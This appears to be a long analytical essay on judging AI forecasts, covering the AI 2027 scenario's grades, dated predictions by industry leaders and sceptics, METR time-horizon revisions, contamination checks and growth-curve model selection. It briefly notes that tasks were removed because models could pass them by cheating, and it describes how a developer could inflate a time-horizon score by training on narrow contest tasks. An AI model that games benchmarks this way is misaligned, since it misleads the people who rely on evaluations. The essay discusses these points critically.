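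A scenario doesn't come with probabilities, so AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. The scenario has valuations of $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, to get there, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

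In February 2026, overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Dividing the scenario's remaining schedule by this figure gives a forecast. The scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, or roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the pace, these become months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

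The same data could have produced a higher grade. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors did not want these to dominate the result because they consider direct signs of capability more informative. That reason is sensible, but the choice of method changed the grade by up to 26 percentage points.

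Individual results varied even more. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, against a prediction of $18 billion. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they first published, which contained an error.

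The worst grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe uplift directly, and that the grade was so low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of April 2025 uplift. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project (2026) said this revision arguably made the grading too harsh.

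Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the overall grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. Part of the increase may come from a change in what they counted. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 computing predictions. They also began grading uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

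The scenario did worst on politics and public opinion. Its section for mid-2026 has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring computing power, neither of which seems to have happened. The authors call public attention to AI their biggest error, but they wonder whether they chose a poor survey question to measure it, since AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that the authors mostly notice people who already react to AI news, and trusted the survey more. Kokotajlo agreed that people who know nothing else should trust the survey more. Another objection was that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so including it made the scenario's technical forecasts look worse than they were.

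As Todd notes, AI 2027 was closer to its authors' most likely path than to their median, so a multiplier below 1 does not mean that they expected too much. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail, so someone can think 2027 the most likely single year and still put more than half of the probability on later ones. The scenario's superhuman coder, an AI that matches the company's best engineer at any coding task, arrives in March 2027, while the authors' rough median at the time was 2028. Arrival in the middle of 2028 would have meant about 60% of the scenario's pace, so a real pace of 70% to 90% is slower than the scenario but faster than the median. (Lifland's own median was 2030.) In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by an amount the scenario reaches five months later. Even Kokotajlo's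 August model had put the probability of this below 4%.

### Benjamin Todd's review

Todd, the LEAP panelist whose October 2026 review appears in the previous section, also graded his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated progress. Of his rough figures for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four were too low.

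His formal forecasts, made after he joined LEAP in August 2025, had a similar pattern. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score passed that a year early. His LiveCodeBench Pro forecast of 23% for the same date was also much too low. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours by the end of 2026 when most panelists expected about three. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion, may turn out too high. By his count, three of five results fell within his intervals or were on course to, and his forecasts for the other two were too low. He attributes the early errors mainly to forecasting halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024.

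Todd expected more progress than most panelists on the benchmarks, but not on the hardest mathematics. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, while the median LEAP expert gave 10%. We therefore can't label forecasters as optimists or pessimists across all questions.

He ranks AI company leaders highly among the groups he compares. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. He also considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

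### Company leaders' dated claims

It is generous to call it a small error when six months stretches to 18. A stricter test counts a dated claim as a miss if it hasn't come true by its date. The State of AI Report, an annual review that has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, defends this rule on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

| Source and date | Claim | Due | Result |
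|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians | Within about a year | Roughly on time |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
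| Elon Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks the first three as missed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure the share. Even if he had been right, the share would have been a poor measure of productivity. In autumn 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, but they estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

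Altman, who runs OpenAI, was wrong about agents for most kinds of work, though they did catch on among programmers. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. AI 2027 was much closer than Altman. It described the agents of 2025 as useful for coding but otherwise unreliable and little used.

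Musk has kept moving his predicted date, each time placing the event between one and two years away. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that the claim Musk made in August 2026 closely resembles his 2024 claim, with the deadline two years later. Between those claims, Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive in 2026 "for sure" if it did not come sooner.

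Bold claims from industry sometimes come true on time. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year, and by the following summer AI was settling open research questions.

Anthropic's claim about powerful AI matters most for planning, and its deadline has not yet passed. The company told the US government that it expected systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the claim testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. On his reading, powerful AI could do AI research with virtually no human help, as well as most scientific and office work that people can do remotely. The prediction has failed if AI is obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027. Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%,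 in which case one failure should not count too heavily against the company.

He also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to the progress we should see on the way. AI would need to make research engineers about 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times in June and five times in September. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average coding speed-up of four times, ahead of this schedule. But Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only two times, well behind it. Staff may overestimate their own gains, so the survey isn't conclusive.

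### Sceptics' dated claims

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. One of his reasons was METR's trend, which he took to imply a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Todd notes that AI had already reached the three-hour 80% horizon in April. The trend Greenblatt used to argue against Anthropic's date was therefore too slow, even if that date proves far too early.

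The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made more predictions with deadlines than most critics of the AI industry. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) predicted with "high confidence" that human-level AI would not arrive that year. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten challenges he had set with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct and predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 either.

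Jessica Taylor, who grades other people's forecasts every year, agrees in *2025 in AI predictions* that Marcus was right about the challenges, though she thinks AI could perhaps pass the one on reading comprehension. In September 2026, Marcus still put the number of challenges solved at about zero.

Marcus has a good record on the claims he chose, but predictions that nothing dramatic will happen within 12 months usually come true, and they don't show whether someone can tell fast progress from slow. He did worse when he judged a specific claim about the pace of progress, Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

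### How much one record can show

Most individuals have too few resolved forecasts for us to measure their calibration. Suppose AI completes, by the end of the year, all five tasks to which Cotra gave an 80% probability. If her probabilities were right and the tasks independent, this would happen 33% of the time. If the true probability of each were 95%, it would happen 77% of the time. Completing all five would therefore be only 2.4 times as likely if she had been far too cautious as if she had been right.

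A short track record is even less informative when the predictions are loosely worded. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but he did not specify a success rate. If he meant 50%, the prediction came true several months early, because METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6. If he meant 80%, it was probably wrong, because the longest horizon had reached only about three hours in April.

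Forecasters who grade themselves have a conflict of interest, although they don't always grade in their own favor. Cotra's two AI assistants disagreed about the birthday party, so she had to choose between them. The AI Futures Project gave itself 17% on uplift but later dropped some of its worst results. Outside graders can avoid this conflict, but they still choose whom to grade. The AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five predictions by September 2026, and it deliberately collects the loudest ones. Taylor found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive near-term progress. Her result is compatible with expert panels underestimating AI over the same period.

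Counting late arrivals as misses also ignores how late they were. In 2024 the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks this as false. But according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one about nine months after McLaughlin's deadline, which would make his date much closer than the median from the researchers surveyed that December.

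## Did the capability change faster than expected, or did the measurement change?

In January 2026 METR cut its time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by more than half and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by more than half. The models hadn't changed, but METR had revised its tasks and the software it used to run them. That revision alone could make an earlier forecast of METR's figures look more or less accurate. Before forecasters learn from a surprise, they have to check that it came from a change in the AI and not in the measurement.

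### The same models on different tasks

The revision, Time Horizon 1.1, removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 others, which took the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, including these five. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

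| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Measured growth became faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. Opus 4.5 had 34 times the horizon of the later version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 89 times on the new ones, a difference of 1.4 doublings. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, so the measured horizon grew 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

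One online commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, called the faster growth the most relevant news in the update. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, so forecasters had good reason to correct their estimate of how fast AI had been improving since 2023, but no reason to conclude that AI had sped up in January. Even the correction is uncertain, because METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

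### How wide the intervals are

The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the upper limit of the model's ability, and it had no tasks longer than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours.

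Near this limit, statistical choices also matter. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. In one test, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

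The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's value because METR had no valid human timing, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. By METR's own analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because if every task is really half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the growth rate stays the same. (If METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong as well, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.)

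Forecasters should therefore trust a surprise about the trend more than a surprise about one model's horizon. However, overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises both estimates, and comparing the models task by task can reveal an improvement that the intervals obscure.

The same number of doublings can also represent different gains. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. A forecaster who greatly underestimated the first rise may have underestimated real progress only slightly.

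### Starting values, elicitation and leaked answers

Some surprises occur because the forecast started from an out-of-date value, as with the revenue question in AI Digest's survey. Time-horizon forecasts are prone to this because METR doesn't test every model, and each evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. After an update in May 2026, its website still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so a forecast based on the latest published record might have started behind the frontier.

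A score can also jump because testers have become better at elicitation, or getting a model's best performance out of it, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or a larger computing budget. When METR switched software, it ran several models on the old tasks with both systems. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Someone unaware of the switch might have thought that the models had got worse. Testers can detect such an effect by running an older model with the new set-up. If it improves as much as the newer model did, the ability was already there, and the forecaster was wrong about when it appeared rather than about recent progress.

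Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can repeat solutions it has already seen. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and can check for contamination by leaving out the public ones. For most models, this changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cuts the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

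Contamination probably did not cause this drop, although the drop looks suspicious. Almost all of it came from RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems are all public. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. METR's analyst suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

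The choice of tasks greatly affects the size of the surprise. Opus 4.5 came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about five hours. On all the tasks, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings ahead. If we count only the private tasks and assume that Opus 4.5 stays near five hours, Opus 4.6 is about half a doubling ahead, which is close to the normal pace since 2023. The evidence that forecasts were too low became stronger in May, when METR estimated Mythos's 80% horizon at twice the record as of April.

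A company could also raise its model's score without seeing any answers, by training the model on similar problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests would make a model better at hacking, but its longer time horizon would suggest that it had improved more broadly.

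### The 27-hour horizon

By 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new, harder set. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is between the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and the 89 days it gave for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a further acceleration.

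The 27 hours may not be comparable with Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026, because she was forecasting results on the old kind of task, and 27 hours on one set of tasks may not equal 27 hours on another. Her January forecast had a median of 24 hours, and in March she raised her guess to over 100 hours. If the figures were comparable, her January forecast would have been nearly right, and she would have been wrong to raise it.

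The January revision gives a rough idea of how large the difference could be. It lowered one model's horizon by 57% and raised another's by 55%. If the November tasks changed the scale by similar amounts, 27 hours on the new set could correspond to anything from 17 to 63 hours on the old one. Cotra's original range was 15 to 40 hours, so 17 is near the bottom and 63 is far above the top. The true difference could be larger, because the new tasks are much longer. A fair comparison needs several models that METR has run on both sets and whose horizons both sets can measure.

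Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that most human times in the new set are estimates. Cost is one reason to estimate. Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wonders whether a time horizon of several weeks means much, since people can divide most projects of that length into shorter tasks.

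### Work that is hard to check

Most of the measured gains are on tasks that a program can grade. Companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is a matter of opinion or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI has the same reservation about the acceleration it found.

METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models had still improved at the task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Models were worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few tasks that require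 judgement to calculate a reliable growth rate yet.

Tests of practical work show a similar gap. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

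*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most sweeping criticism. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam compares the 80% horizon on employees' real tasks with estimates based on METR's chart. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job that an office can hand to AI, but it is weaker evidence that METR mismeasured its own tasks. The estimates are extrapolations from Epoch AI's general capability index, not METR measurements, and some tasks that employees assign may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

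### Surprises that the measurement hides

Measurement problems can also make progress look smaller than it is. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Lee notes that the leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Someone who forecast 92% for a new model could be exactly right about the score and still badly underestimate the model's ability.

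Poor elicitation and leaving a strong model untested have the same effect. METR's treatment of human failures may also hide some ability, because it averages only the times of people who completed a task. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A wide interval is no reason to dismiss a surprise either, since the one for Opus 4.6 included 60 hours as well as six.

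A forecaster can check a result in roughly this order, starting with the quickest steps:

1. Reread the question and find out whether its starting value was current when people answered.
2. Confirm that the tasks, scoring and computing budget are the ones the forecast assumed. If they have changed, use only models tested both ways.
3. Look at the interval, and count the tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail.
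4. Run an older model with the new tools and instructions.
5. Repeat the comparison on private or newly written tasks.
6. Look for the same change on a different test, preferably one with human judges.

Forecasters should also look for measurement faults when results match their expectations. If they check only surprising scores, they will explain away real surprises and miss those that a faulty test has hidden.

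## When does a missed forecast show that the forecasting model is wrong?

If an AI system did much better than forecast and the measurement holds up, the forecaster may have been unlucky or may have put a wrong number into a sound model. Or the model may have had the wrong form, so that no choice of numbers would have worked for long. These explanations lead to very different next forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the record time horizon doubles every 207 days, with some random variation because companies release both strong and weak models. The record is now four hours, so the forecaster predicts eight hours for 207 days later, but the actual record on that date is 16 hours.

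| Explanation | What the forecaster should change | Forecast for another 207 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck: one unusually strong model, with the old trend intact | Nothing | 16 hours |
| Wrong parameter: the horizon really doubles every 103.5 days | The doubling time | 64 hours |
| Wrong structure: each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before | The shape of the curve | About 210 hours |

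Statisticians call the last case misspecification, which means that none of the model's parameter settings describes the real process well. The 16-hour result fits all three rows. The forecaster needs a series of results and, ideally, a rival model to tell the cases apart.

### Checking a run of forecasts

In a predictive check, the forecaster assumes that the model is right and calculates how often it would produce results at least as extreme as the real ones. If the model is right, the real outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts.

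Suppose ten test scores come in and five of them land above the forecaster's 80th percentile. A sound model would put two there on average. If the scores are independent, the chance of five or more is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10−*k*), for *k* from 5 to 10,

which is 3.3%. That's low enough to make the forecaster suspect the model, although the check can't tell a wrong parameter from a wrong structure.

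The 3.3% figure is too low if the ten scores share a cause. If one new AI system set all ten and the scores rise and fall entirely together, they are effectively one result, and the chance that all ten land above the 80th percentile is 20%. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of scores (assuming normal distributions), the chance that five or more land above it is about 16%. The 3.3% figure also holds only if the forecaster chose the 80th percentile before seeing the results. Someone who chooses afterwards can usually find a cut-off that makes the results look unusual.

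The four AI outcomes of the 2022 tournament, three benchmark scores and the Olympiad gold, raise the same problem. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the outcomes were independent, and the three benchmark scores were not. Multiplying them anyway gives 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 0.003%, for the superforecasters and about 0.2% for the experts, which makes the outcomes seem to favour the experts by 65 to 1.

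At the other extreme, each group might have believed that the less likely outcomes would happen only if the more likely ones did. Its probability for all four would then equal its lowest single probability: 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio falls to 3.7 to 1. The right figure depends on how closely each group thought the outcomes were linked, and four separate probabilities don't reveal that. (Nor do the tiny products show that either group had a bad model. Four coin tosses in any particular order have a joint probability of only 6%.)

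Selection adds to the difficulty, because people notice surprises and forget the results they expected. The tournament had 38 resolved questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave a distribution for each of 38 independent quantities, about two results would land above the 95th percentile, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. Someone who heard only about those two would think the forecaster was too cautious. Fixing the list of questions in advance and scoring all of them avoids this problem.

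Selective reporting also hides forecasts that were too high, because people rarely announce that an ability failed to arrive. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, nearly two doublings lower. We know about this overshoot because Greenblatt described it in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), where he judged that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

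### Why more data may not help

Bayesian updating raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the data more likely and lowers the rest. Within one model, it only moves probability between that model's possible settings. If all of them are wrong, the forecaster still becomes steadily more confident in the one that makes the data least surprising on average.

For example, suppose that five successive doublings of the time horizon took 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 months. A forecaster with no strong prior view assumes that the doubling time is constant, apart from random variation of about one month either way. The best estimate is the average, six months, with a standard error of 0.45 months. The sixth doubling then takes three months. The model gave a doubling that short a probability of about 0.3%. The forecaster updates correctly, and the estimate falls to 5.5 months. The seventh doubling takes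 two months, so the error grows from 3 months to 3.5.

The order of the results was an earlier warning sign, because five durations in random order would be strictly decreasing only once in 120 times. If only a parameter is wrong, the misses should be in the same direction and about the same size, and re-estimating the parameter should remove them. If the misses keep growing after each correction, the model's structure is probably wrong.

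A forecaster can find a better model structure by updating only if that structure is already among the hypotheses. In practice, this means fitting several kinds of curve to the same data and seeing which predicts best.

### Eight growth curves

Epoch AI made a comparison of this kind in April 2026, using eight curves and four measures of progress. The measures were its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's 50% time horizon on a log scale; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was a straight line, which means constant progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others included curves that speed up gradually, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

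A flexible enough curve will fit any past data, so Epoch AI tested the curves on results left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the results before a cut-off date, measured the curve's errors on results from the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one result and repeated the process.

The industry's best score on the Capabilities Index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate since then at about 15. Two separate lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single-line model would have been misspecified, and refitting it would only have produced a compromise between the two periods.

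A single line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. One possible reason is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

The comparison gives much stronger evidence against the single line than for any one replacement. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice matters a great deal for forecasts, because two straight lines imply steady progress from now on, while a hyperbola implies explosive progress. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a separate line for reasoning models before they existed, which is when forecasters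 most needed it.

### Averaging two trends, and reading raw scores

Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024, and he thinks he also gave too little weight to further acceleration.

When two different trends are plausible, the midpoint between their projections can be a poor forecast. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Projecting from there, the record at the end of 2026 would be about 18 hours under METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, or about 40 hours under its revised figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The average on a log scale is 27 hours, but an interval of 24 to 30 hours around it would exclude both projections. A better forecast would have two peaks, or at least a wide range. Cotra also chose a median between the two projections, but her range was just wide enough to include them.

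Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. Expecting a score to rise by a fixed number of percentage points a year is therefore a structural error. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

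### One wrong number in the biological anchors model

A model with a sound structure can still produce a bad forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", became the most influential AI forecast of its time. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and then calculated when companies could afford it. Her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this date no longer seems plausible, and traces most of the error to one input.

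That input was algorithmic progress, or how fast researchers find ways to get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the amount of computation by the efficiency of the algorithms gives "effective compute". Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, because each year companies used 3.6 times as much computation and used it three times as efficiently. Cotra had expected efficiency to rise by only about 30% a year. On a log scale, that underestimate explains roughly three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth.

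Errors in a growth rate compound. If human-level AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as companies had at the start, reaching it will take 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI would help improve AI, gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

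Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She thought progress towards human-level AI would be slower, so she used a lower rate. But halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so even the unadjusted rate would have been much too low. Later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

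Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the model, expected a new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. That would have meant the model's structure was wrong, but Astral Codex Ten sees no such shift by 2026. The model did have a structural fault in how it handled uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that it used fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, when it should have used distributions that change over time. As a result, the model was overconfident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

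Human-level AI has not arrived, so we can't yet check the other half of the model, the estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs. If that estimate is wrong, the corrected date of 2030 could be wrong even if the growth rate is now right.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The timeline model that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2027 drew a more basic objection. The model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. In one of its two methods, the authors extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon to the length they thought superhuman coding would require. They divided most of their probability between a curve on which the horizon doubled at a constant pace and one on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

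In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique that focused particularly on the second curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value, even a nanosecond. The model also included no uncertainty about the 10%, although this was one of its most important numbers.

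Both curves in the table start from a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025. The table leaves out the authors' further adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Months after April 2025 | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 10,000 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

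After 13 months, the curves differ by about a third of a doubling, which is too little for METR's tests to detect. Two years later, they differ by a factor of more than 100. METR's record in May 2026, at the 13-month mark, was 3.1 hours, above both curves. That doesn't confirm the accelerating curve, because a constant doubling time of about three and a half months would give the same result.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Correcting the main error moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Correcting all the errors that titotal and another critic had found, plus a few small ones the group found itself, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Eli Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

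However, the forecasters concluded that they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. They argued that an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings could never reach. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration at some point, but it doesn't support a rate of 10% per doubling or acceleration that starts immediately. titotal was right that treating the 10% figure as certain made the results look more precise than they were.

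The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal wanted "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation" before people based decisions on it, and declined to offer an alternative, arguing that yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. The authors replied that the alternative to a model is intuition, and that people who ignore AI in their plans implicitly assume it will develop slowly. I think both points can be right, because a weak model can be worth consulting if its probability distributions are wide enough to allow for errors in its structure.

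### Revising the successor

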